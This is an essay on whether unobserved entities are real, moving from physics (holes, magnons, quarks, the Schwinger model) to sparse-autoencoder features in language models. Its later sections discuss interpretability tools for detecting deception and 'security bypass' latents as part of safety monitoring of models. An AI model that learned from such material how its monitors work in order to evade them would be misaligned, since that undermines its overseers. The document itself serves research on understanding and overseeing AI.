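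Engineers inject holes into transistors and use them to control currents, so holes meet Hacking's criterion. But according to Gelfert, we already know that electrons are the only things that move freely through the material. Holes are a collective effect of very many electrons, and physicists call such effects quasi-particles.

Another quasi-particle, the magnon, is even harder to locate. In a magnet at its lowest energy, the spins of N electrons all point the same way. Reversing one electron's spin would reduce the total spin by one unit. A magnon also reduces it by one unit, but the reduction is spread across all N electrons, whose spins each tip slightly and contribute 1/N of a unit.

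Hacking said the clinching evidence for electron spin was that experimenters could put a spin on electrons and use it. Gelfert points out that experimenters have done this with quasi-particles too, by injecting quasi-particles that have a chosen spin from one thin film into another.

Gelfert thinks this leaves the entity realist with two bad options. One is to accept every quasi-particle as an entity in addition to the electrons, although the electrons and atoms already account for everything that happens. The other is to reject quasi-particles, but then the realist needs a theory to explain why many electrons together behave so much like a particle, and Hacking wanted to do without theories.

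Gelfert also objects that nobody can say which electrons make up a particular magnon. The same 10²³ or so electrons can support several kinds of quasi-particle at once. He compares this to the possibility that a different person committed each of the murders attributed to Jack the Ripper, in which case the name would not refer to anyone, even though the murders were real.

### As real as a share price

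The philosopher Brigitte Falkenburg replied in 2007 that quasi-particles are as real as the price of a share. *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010), a blog post on condensed-matter physics, quotes her argument and agrees with it. A share price is a collective effect of all the investors' actions. Traders can manipulate it by buying and selling, and a sudden fall can damage an economy. Nobody would conclude that share prices do not exist, and Falkenburg contrasts them with Pegasus, the winged horse, which exists only in myths.

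Gelfert replied in a comment below the post. His main point was that Hacking's criterion cannot by itself settle what is real. He said that quasi-particles are obviously "real enough" in the sense that people can manipulate them, and that he did not feel strongly about the word. He even thought the share price supported him, since it is only the price at which people are willing to trade.

Falkenburg and Gelfert agree about what happens in a crystal but mean different things by "real". For Falkenburg, a thing is real if it occurs in the actual world, has effects, and has properties that people know how to measure. Gelfert means a separate thing of its own kind, which one can pick out and count without referring to the behaviour of something else. Holes are real in Falkenburg's sense but not in Gelfert's. Ruyant, in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice*, argues that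 entity realism works only with a modest, practical notion of reality, which is closer to Falkenburg's.

Falkenburg's sense of "real" is more useful for prediction. Someone designing a transistor needs to know how holes will behave and gains nothing by calling them unreal. Gelfert's sense matters when we ask what would happen in other circumstances. For example, a hole cannot leave the crystal as an electron can, because it does not exist without the electrons around it.

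Some quarks are rather like quasi-particles. The quark in Serber's calculation of magnetic moments has a third of the proton's mass. It is a light QCD quark together with the gluons and short-lived quark-antiquark pairs around it, and physicists call this heavier object a constituent quark. It is useful in calculations, but nobody can say exactly which gluons belong to it.

### Can we find quarks without assuming them?

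In *A simple explanation of the non-appearance of physical gluons and quarks*, Hansson goes further and argues that even the lighter quarks of QCD are "merely artifacts of an approximation method". In Hansson's view, the usual calculation starts from free quarks and gluons, but the exact theory contains no such particles, because the colour force acts on itself and quarks are never free of it.

Buchholz (1996), in *Quarks, Gluons, Colour*, argues that we can't learn what exists from the list of fields in a theory's equations. Physicists can write some theories in two ways, with different fields and different numbers of force-carrying particles. A force that is strong in one version is weak in the other, yet both versions give the same values for everything an experiment could measure. Buchholz proposes to start from these measurable quantities, called observables, and to count a confined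 particle as real only if we can recover it from them.

Buchholz looks at the observables over shorter and shorter distances and times, allowing the energy to rise as quantum mechanics requires. In the limit, they form a theory of their own, which may contain different particles from those we detect at larger distances. Charged particles are difficult to find this way because the observables are neutral. But one can take a neutral pair of opposite charges and move one of them so far away that it no longer affects any local measurement. What remains looks like a single charge. Sergio Doplicher and John Roberts proved that, under suitable conditions, the observables determine the charged fields and their symmetries uniquely. If the short-distance theory contains a particle that the fields of the original theory cannot create, Buchholz counts the particle as confined.

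He tests this on the Schwinger model, a theory of electric charges in a world with one dimension of space. Physicists usually say that the electric force binds opposite charges so tightly that only neutral pairs appear. But the observables are exactly the same as in a theory with no charges or forces, only a single field φ whose neutral particles have mass m and never interact. It seems we could say either that the charges are confined or that they never existed.

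To see what happens at short distances, we need two facts about this field. In suitable units, when the field is not changing with time, each small piece of the line has an energy density of

½(dφ/dx)² + ½m²φ²,

and the charge between two points is proportional to the difference between the values of φ at those points. A net charge therefore requires φ to step from one value to another and stay there. At least one of the two values is not zero, so the second term adds the same energy to every metre of the line, without end. The total is infinite, which is why we never find a net charge at ordinary distances.

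Looking at the model at λ times the original length scale is like replacing m with λm. As λ approaches zero, the second term disappears. The step then has energy only where φ is changing, so a charge with finite energy can exist. Buchholz's full calculation, which includes quantum effects, confirms that the short-distance theory contains a massless charged particle.

In the Schwinger model, the charged particle is there whichever version of the theory one starts with, but the causal explanation of its confinement depends on the version. In one version a strong force holds charges together, and in the other there are no forces at all. Buchholz concludes that the particle is a fact and that the force may be a "theoretical fiction". This is almost the reverse of entity realism, which treats causes as the safest part of our knowledge.

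Buchholz expected QCD to contain quarks, gluons and colour in the same sense, since its force becomes weak at short distances. He admitted that this was "fiction at present", because nobody had constructed the theory rigorously. The OpenAI proof that Gross's committee checked covers only gluons. Finding quarks this way would require constructing QCD with quarks and analysing its short-distance limit. Even a complete proof would show only that QCD contains quarks, and we would still need experiments to test whether QCD describes the world.

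### Six tests

These arguments and the history of quarks suggest six tests for whether an unobserved thing is real.

| Test | Question | How quarks did |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Does it explain which cases occur and which do not? | They explained the families of hadrons and why the phi meson rarely decays into a rho and a pion. |
| Independent measurement | Do methods that rely on different assumptions agree about its properties? | Electrons and neutrinos gave consistent charges, and pion decay and annihilation gave the same number of colours. |
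| Intervention | Does acting on it have the effects one would expect? | Electrons scatter off quarks as expected, but nobody can pick out one quark and change it. |
| New prediction | Does it lead to correct predictions about things nobody has yet observed? | Physicists predicted mesons with a single charm quark before finding them. |
| Uniqueness of the description | Do all equally good descriptions of the evidence include it? | Photon collisions mostly favoured fractional charges, but Buchholz could not show that QCD meets his criterion. |
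| Support from a theory | Does a well-tested theory explain why it exists and behaves as it does? | QCD explains why quarks are almost free when an electron hits them, and simulations of it support confinement. |

Something that does not exist can pass one of these tests. Phlogiston passed a version of the intervention test, and Fresnel's theory of waves in the ether correctly implied a bright spot that nobody had looked for. The eightfold way classified hadrons and predicted the omega-minus without assuming that quarks exist. It is much harder for something that does not exist to pass several tests when it could have failed each one separately.

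The tests also don't all need to give a strong result. Quarks did worst on intervention, the test Hacking considered most important, but physicists accepted them because the other evidence was so good. Neural network researchers are in nearly the opposite position, since they can change any activation they like.

Support from a theory also matters because it can show what kind of thing has passed the other tests. Holes, for example, have measurable properties and respond predictably when engineers manipulate them. The theory of semiconductors explains why, and implies that nobody will ever find a hole outside a material.

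## How are features extracted, and what is claimed in calling one real?

Researchers must settle what a feature is before they can apply these tests to one. Quarks were proposed with a definite charge and spin, which experimenters could try to measure. But researchers who agree about every number inside a network can still disagree over whether it has a deception feature, because they mean different things by the phrase. Their main method of looking for features, the sparse autoencoder, also assumes that features take a particular form.

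### Properties as directions

The assumption is that a network represents a property as a direction in the space of its activations. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. If an activation is a list of 512 numbers, a direction is also a list of 512 numbers, and the network represents Arabic text by adding some multiple of the "Arabic" list to whatever else is there. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early and influential paper from Anthropic, write an activation x as

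x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, each f is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a constant.

Storing a property as a direction would be convenient for a network. A neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, which measures how far the activation extends in one direction, so it can read the property in a single step. Some early language models, which assigned each word a list of numbers, had already provided evidence for this kind of storage. Taking the list for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gave a list close to the one for "queen".

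Bricken and colleagues also mention an apparent counterexample. In 2022 researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found no simple direction that revealed whether the piece on a given square was black or white. Neel Nanda then showed that the network did represent the board in directions, but they indicated whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than its color.

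### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition allows a layer to have more of these directions than neurons. The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, one multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Reading feature 1 gives 1, as it should, but reading features 2 and 3 gives −0.5 each although neither is present. This error is called interference. A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero removes it, but only when one feature is present at a time:

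| Features present | Activation | Readings of 1, 2 and 3 | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, each appears at half its true strength, and when all three are present they cancel completely. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, with each absent from most inputs. If each of the three appears independently on 5% of inputs, two or more appear together on only 0.7%. Interference is also weaker in larger layers. With 1,000 neurons, the typical interference between two randomly chosen directions is about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in this example.

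The example also shows how superposition can produce mixed neurons. The first neuron responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the other two. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

However, a mixed neuron does not prove superposition, as their own toy example shows. Suppose a model has one neuron, which can only be on or off. Each input has one of four equally common properties, and each property calls for a different next word. If the neuron responds to one property, the model can identify the next word a quarter of the time, and otherwise three equally likely words remain. Its average error, on the usual logarithmic scale, is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to two unrelated properties, two equally likely words always remain, and the error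 is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training would favour the mixed neuron, even though it stores no overlapping directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

If there is superposition, a researcher who has only the activations must work out both the directions and the strengths. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. The encoder calculates a strength for each latent, and the decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

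encoder: f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

decoder: x̂ = Df + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W and D are tables of adjustable numbers, b and c are adjustable lists, and the columns of D are the directions. Training adjusts all of them to make the loss as small as possible on average:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its copy. The second is a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. The directions must have length 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the method with these two terms.

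To work one activation through, suppose training has found the three directions above and uses them for both W and D. Let b be zero, let each entry of c be −0.1, and let λ be 0.2. For the activation (2, 0.1), the readings are 2, −0.91 and −1.09. Adding c gives 1.9, −1.01 and −1.19, and ReLU leaves strengths of 1.9, 0 and 0. The copy is 1.9 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 0), so

loss = (0.1² + 0.1²) + 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.02 + 0.38 = 0.40.

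Strengths of 2.06 for the first latent and 0.12 for the second would have given no reconstruction error but a penalty of 0.2 × 2.18 ≈ 0.44. The simpler, slightly inaccurate description has a lower loss.

It is wrong in two ways. First, the strength is 1.9 rather than 2 because the penalty shrinks every strength a little. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues' 2026 survey of 138 studies. One design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, and another, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each latent.

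The copy also leaves out the 0.1 in the second position, which could be noise or a faint trace of feature 2. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that TopK and JumpReLU assume that a feature is rarely both weak and important. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and that they are directions, though they may think their results come from the data alone.

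Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The loss depends only on the activations, not on what the network does with them. They saw this as an advantage because it let them use a latent's effects on the output as a separate check. They also avoided more powerful methods of finding directions, partly because these might recover features that the network itself cannot read.

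### What the reconstruction leaves out

What an autoencoder leaves out can matter a great deal in a large model. In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The reconstruction error also complicates experiments. Suppose we want to remove feature 1 from the activation (2, 0.1). Setting its latent to zero and passing on the decoder's output gives (0, 0), which removes the reconstruction error along with the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend removing only the latent's contribution from the original activation. Here that means subtracting 1.9 × (1, 0), which leaves (0.1, 0.1). Any change in the model's behaviour is then due to the edit and not to the reconstruction error.

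### How latents get their labels

Training produces directions without names, and with millions of latents to name, researchers usually leave the job to another language model. They collect the passages on which a latent was most active, mark the words where it was active, and ask the model for a short description. They test the description by giving it to a model that has not seen those passages and asking it to predict which new passages will activate the latent. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead has a language model put the latent's representation itself into words.

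The examples that activate a latent most strongly can be misleading about what it does. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found latents in a small model that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when the model processed relative clauses. Across a whole dataset, many of these latents looked like detectors for something more specific, because their strongest examples were of one narrow type. A labelling model given only those examples would have missed what the latents did in the sentences Smith was studying.

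Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples. A better test uses new passages, including some where a wrong label would fail. For a latent labelled "deception", these might include a description of a surprise party, a magician's patter and a news report about fraud. The label should also fit its latent better than it fits others. Good scores are not enough, since in some tests latents from networks with random parameters scored about as well on average as those from trained networks.

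A label can also describe what a latent does to the output rather than what activates it. For example, a latent that is active on questions about chemical weapons might make the model more likely to refuse. Labeling it only "chemical weapons" or only "refusal" would then be incomplete.

### What laboratories use in late 2026

Google DeepMind has made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, while Anthropic still uses them alongside several newer methods. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour. Researchers typically find a transcript in which a model did something worrying, check which latents were active, and look for the same latents in other transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, lists labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame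 over moral wrongdoing".

The same update points out that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95, when the correct answer is 88. The most active latents of an ordinary autoencoder concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the most active averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Another model judged the averaged latents to be the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The averaged latents were worse for picking out a particular turn from ten, with 74% correct against 95% for the ordinary ones.

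Other methods change what the researcher extracts:

- A transcoder imitates what a part of the network does to its input, instead of copying a single activation. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, substitutes transcoders for parts of a model and draws graphs of how their units affect one another.
- A natural language autoencoder has no fixed list of latents. One language model describes an activation in ordinary sentences, and a second rebuilds the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this recovers 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. It helped them trace unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data, but the descriptions also contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions.
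- The Jacobian lens reads out concepts from a model's middle layers by estimating how small changes there affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, for October, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest estimates.
- Some researchers have gone back to single neurons, which need no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

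Lindsey writes that his team at Anthropic has also changed its aims. It used to focus mainly on decomposing networks into interpretable components to understand them fully, but over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change earlier. In March 2025 it reported that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that December, Nanda, Smith and colleagues described a general move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

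Less is known about OpenAI. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, published by The Information, reports that OpenAI held talks with the interpretability company Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Goodfire's work on neurons.

Sparse autoencoders remain useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe for deception needs labelled examples of it first. But the popularity of sparse autoencoders is poor evidence for or against features being real.

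### Five claims

Someone who says that a model has a real deception feature could mean any of five things.

The weakest claim in calling a feature real is that the information is present, so that one can tell from the activations whether a text is deceptive. A probe can show this, but it doesn't show much, because the text itself contains the same information and nobody would say that a page of text has a deception feature.

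Calling a feature real could also mean that the network uses the information the feature carries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, count a pattern as a representation only if it carries information about a property and the network relies on that information for its task. They also require that the pattern be able to misrepresent. For example, copying the pattern for Arabic into the processing of an English sentence should make the model more likely to treat the sentence as Arabic. This requirement rules out a pattern whose removal merely makes the model worse at everything.

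A third possibility is that the latent is a natural unit of the network's computation, rather than a fragment of one or a blend of several. Smith gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately, with six directions. An autoencoder with enough latents might instead learn nine, one for each combination, and the penalty on strengths encourages this. Suppose "red" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1. Describing a red square with two latents then incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent for red squares needs a strength of √2, the length of the combined arrow, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Both copies are perfect, so the single latent gives the lower loss.

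A feature can also be split across latents. Researchers have found a latent for words beginning with S that was inactive on the word "short", because a latent for that particular word encoded its first letter instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive latent doesn't mean the information is absent.

The claim might instead be that the latent's label is right. A latent can be a natural unit and still be hard to label. Smith gives the example of a counter that tracks how many times the network has repeated some internal step, a number that corresponds to nothing in the text. Even an apparently simple label can be ambiguous. Williams and colleagues note that representing a concept is different from representing a fact, and that believing something is different from intending to bring it about. A latent labelled "deception" might be active because the topic has come up, because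 the model represents someone as lying, or because the model is about to lie.

Finally, they could mean that other networks have the same feature, which would suggest that it reflects something about the data or the task rather than an accident of one training run. Physicists could assume that a measurement on one proton applied to the rest, because all protons are alike. But separately trained networks can differ, so a feature might be a real part of one network and absent from another.

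### Who accepts which claims

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, but argued that several of their features had specific effects on the output, that a typical feature was interpretable, and that similar features in different models suggested "some existence beyond individual models". In 2024 Anthropic researchers scaled the method up, extracting up to 34 million latents from a Claude model, and suggested there might be orders of magnitude more to find.

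Smith argues against what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, the view behind this kind of catalogue. According to this hypothesis, a network's whole computation consists of interactions between directions, each with one meaning that people can understand in isolation. Smith accepts that networks represent many properties as directions, but thinks this is a much weaker claim. For instance, it is unclear what counts as one simple concept. "Dog" might be a single feature, or a combination of features for different breeds. A longer catalogue does not settle this, because an autoencoder with enough latents could assign a separate latent to every activation it was given.

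His deeper objection is that a network may have knowledge that isn't represented anywhere in it. Many small parts of a chess program might together produce legal knight moves, with no single direction representing the rule. Even where there is a direction, pointing to it may not explain much. Saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" doesn't tell us whether it responds only to the alphabet or also to grammar.

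Other researchers are more optimistic. Peng, Kleinberg, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that basic features exist and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the steps it carries out, and they compare features to subatomic particles that researchers have to posit and discover. On their view, an explanation is faithful if it reproduces the network's activations at every layer, not only its final answers. They do not assume that sparse autoencoders find the right features, and they admit that the whole project depends on an unproved conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network.

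Their standard of faithfulness rules out a theory that gets the right outputs by the wrong process. But it is not enough by itself to choose between two exact descriptions of the same activation, such as the two ways of splitting (3, 1) given earlier.

Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true division. They think that separating an internal pattern from what it stands for lets researchers study either one before settling the other, but they insist that the model must use the pattern. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some probes for truth had learned things that only correlated with truth in the training data. Later researchers changed the activations along a candidate truth direction and got models to treat false statements as true, which is better evidence that the models relied on that direction.

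Most recently, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, argues that researchers misread their early evidence for superposition and gave up on neurons too early. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures could be explained by how the neuron had developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together.

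The table shows where each of them stands.

| | Present | Used | Natural unit | Label right | In other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for those studied closely | Undecided | Usually | Some evidence |
| Smith | Yes, for many | Yes, for many | Doubtful in general | Doubtful in general | Not assumed |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Required | Required | Yes, but perhaps not latents | Possible, if people can grasp the concept | Not required |
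| Williams and colleagues | Required | Required | No single correct division | A separate question | Open |
| Cammarata | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most neurons | Yes, for most neurons | Not required |

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. They are still a striking change from 2023, when the median neuron in Anthropic's small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, also describes neurons as sparse and predictable.

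Neurons also have an advantage over latents because the division into neurons is part of the network's own arithmetic, whereas a researcher has to train a second network to get latents. The network applies its nonlinear rule to each neuron separately, and each neuron then adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the activation that later layers receive. But Shone and Dunlap report that models spread individual facts over many neurons, so the unit that matters for a fact may be a group of neurons.

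## Would another analysis find the same features?

Buchholz proposed counting a confined particle as real only if physicists can recover it from measurable quantities. A similar test for a feature is whether researchers find it again when they analyse the same network another way. Often they do not, and Smith's example of coloured shapes shows one reason.

The network in that example represents three colours and three shapes separately. If every input is a single coloured shape, an autoencoder with nine latents still gets a lower loss by learning the nine combinations, because the sparsity penalty is √2 for one "red triangle" latent and 2 for separate "red" and "triangle" latents. Six latents cannot cover nine combinations, so an autoencoder with only six gets a lower loss by learning the three colours and three shapes, unless the penalty is very heavy. The two autoencoders learn different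 features from the same network because they have different numbers of latents.

The network may still compute with colour and shape separately. For example, a later neuron that helps produce the word "red" might depend only on the red direction. We could see the difference between the two autoencoders by showing the network a red star, a shape missing from their training data. In the six-latent autoencoder, the red latent would activate as usual. In the nine-latent one, the latents for red triangles, red squares and red circles would all activate partly, and their labels would be misleading.

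### Autoencoders of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders of different sizes find the same units. They used eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two for a Gemma model. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete, and none of its units can be broken into simpler ones.

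To find what a smaller autoencoder had missed, they added latents to it from a larger one. A latent that made the copies of the activations more accurate supplied something the smaller autoencoder lacked, while one that made them less accurate duplicated something already there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they mostly used the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In GPT-2, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve it. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 were new by this measure, including one for the phrase "make sure".

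Large autoencoders contain latents that seem to be combinations, which is a more serious problem for the idea of basic units than the gaps expected in a small catalogue. Leask and colleagues trained a further autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents to see whether a few simpler directions could rebuild each one. It used about four of its 2,304 units for a typical latent. A latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, combined units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's units, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The units also resembled the latents of a smaller autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2.

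However, these combinations accounted for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. A network could also have a genuine Einstein unit whose direction is close to the directions for related ideas. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing a size that suits the task.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found that latents in wider autoencoders also miss, on average, more of the text their labels describe. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a latent, and checked whether the latent responded. In an autoencoder with about a million latents, they found 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, but 82 of these responded to no more than half of the new texts. People rated 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from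 the originals, so poor texts don't explain most of the misses.

The loss does little to prevent this. It penalises the total strength of the latents, so if two latents point in the same direction and each responds to a different half of all Arabic texts, their combined penalty is no larger than that of a single Arabic latent. A larger set of latents can therefore be less reliable for judging whether a feature is absent.

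### The same data from a different random start

Training an autoencoder begins with random values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, and changed only these starting values. Both autoencoders had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order.

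Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized the average similarity. They did this once for the encoder's directions and once for the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

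Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. A researcher who had trained only the other autoencoder would not have found it.

The amount of agreement depends on the autoencoder's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older design, which penalises strengths, than with TopK, and more after longer training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one design for Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The copies were already nearly as accurate after 5 million, so an accurate copy does not show that the latents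 have settled.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starts. They counted a latent as found again if any decoder direction in another run had a similarity to it of at least 0.7, a looser standard than Paulo and Belrose used. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few were close to that figure. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

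Removing the stable latents harmed both the copies and GPT-2's next-word predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The test removed more unstable latents because they are active less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

Even the unstable latents, taken together, covered much the same region of the space of activations in different runs. In the earlier example of the activation (3, 1), one run might find the two axes and another the two diagonals. Either pair of arrows can describe every point on the same sheet of paper. By a standard like Buchholz's, we would have reason to believe that the sheet is real, but not that either pair of arrows is.

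### Autoencoders with random parts

Latents might score well on the measures researchers use to judge them even if they had little to do with the network's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

They began with artificial data built from known directions. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. When every direction was equally common, BatchTopK, a popular autoencoder design, reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another design, TopK, found almost all of them, so the data contained enough information to recover them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and three other designs found 7–9%. Nearly all the directions found were among the most common.

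They then trained autoencoders on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, while holding some parts at random values:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions never change. Training adjusts only when each latent is active and how strongly.
- With a frozen encoder, random directions largely determine what each latent responds to. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

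The table gives results for BatchTopK on one layer. "Finding a concept" measures how accurately texts can be classified by properties such as topic or sentiment using a single latent. Guessing would score 0.5. "Editing a fact" involves, for example, replacing some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

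| Version | Variation reproduced | Finding a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Latents with a soft-frozen decoder were also about as easy to describe, scoring 0.88 on average against 0.90 for full training.

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but they take the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline comes close on every score. Across several layers and two models, full training was significantly better at reproducing variation in all 30 statistical comparisons, at finding concepts in 21 and at editing facts in 20.

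The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds, because this baseline could still learn a great deal. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a direction that the network uses. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

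The fully frozen versions are a better test. They are clearly worse at editing facts but surprisingly good at finding concepts. Among 73,728 latents, one will probably track a common topic by luck, so a latent that picks out a concept or has a good description may not be a natural unit of the network. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on autoencoders.

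Researchers can also randomise the network itself, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They found the similar description scores mentioned earlier. This can happen because the word "Monday" enters an untrained network as the same list of numbers every time. Later activations still carry traces of it, so an autoencoder can find a latent that responds to "Monday". The label would be right, but the network would not have learned to do anything with the information.

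### Controlling false discoveries

Anyone who searches thousands of latents for a connection with some property will find a few by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used a statistical method called knockoffs to limit such mistakes when looking for latents connected with whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. For each latent, the method generates an artificial variable that is correlated with the other latents in the same way but carries no extra information about the sentence's sentiment.

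A classifier then receives all the latents and all the knockoffs, and gives each a weight. The score for a latent is

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|.

A latent that adds no information should be as likely to score below zero as above it. So the number of latents that score below −t is an estimate of how many useless ones scored above t by chance.

Enkhbayar examined the 512 most active of 32,768 latents for a layer of Pythia 70M, and aimed for at most 10% false discoveries. At a threshold of 0.158, the method selected 129 latents. It estimates the share of false discoveries by adding 1, as a precaution, to the number of latents below −0.158 and dividing by the number selected. At most 11 latents can have been below −0.158, since (1 + 11)/129 is about 9% and a twelfth would have raised the estimate above 10%.

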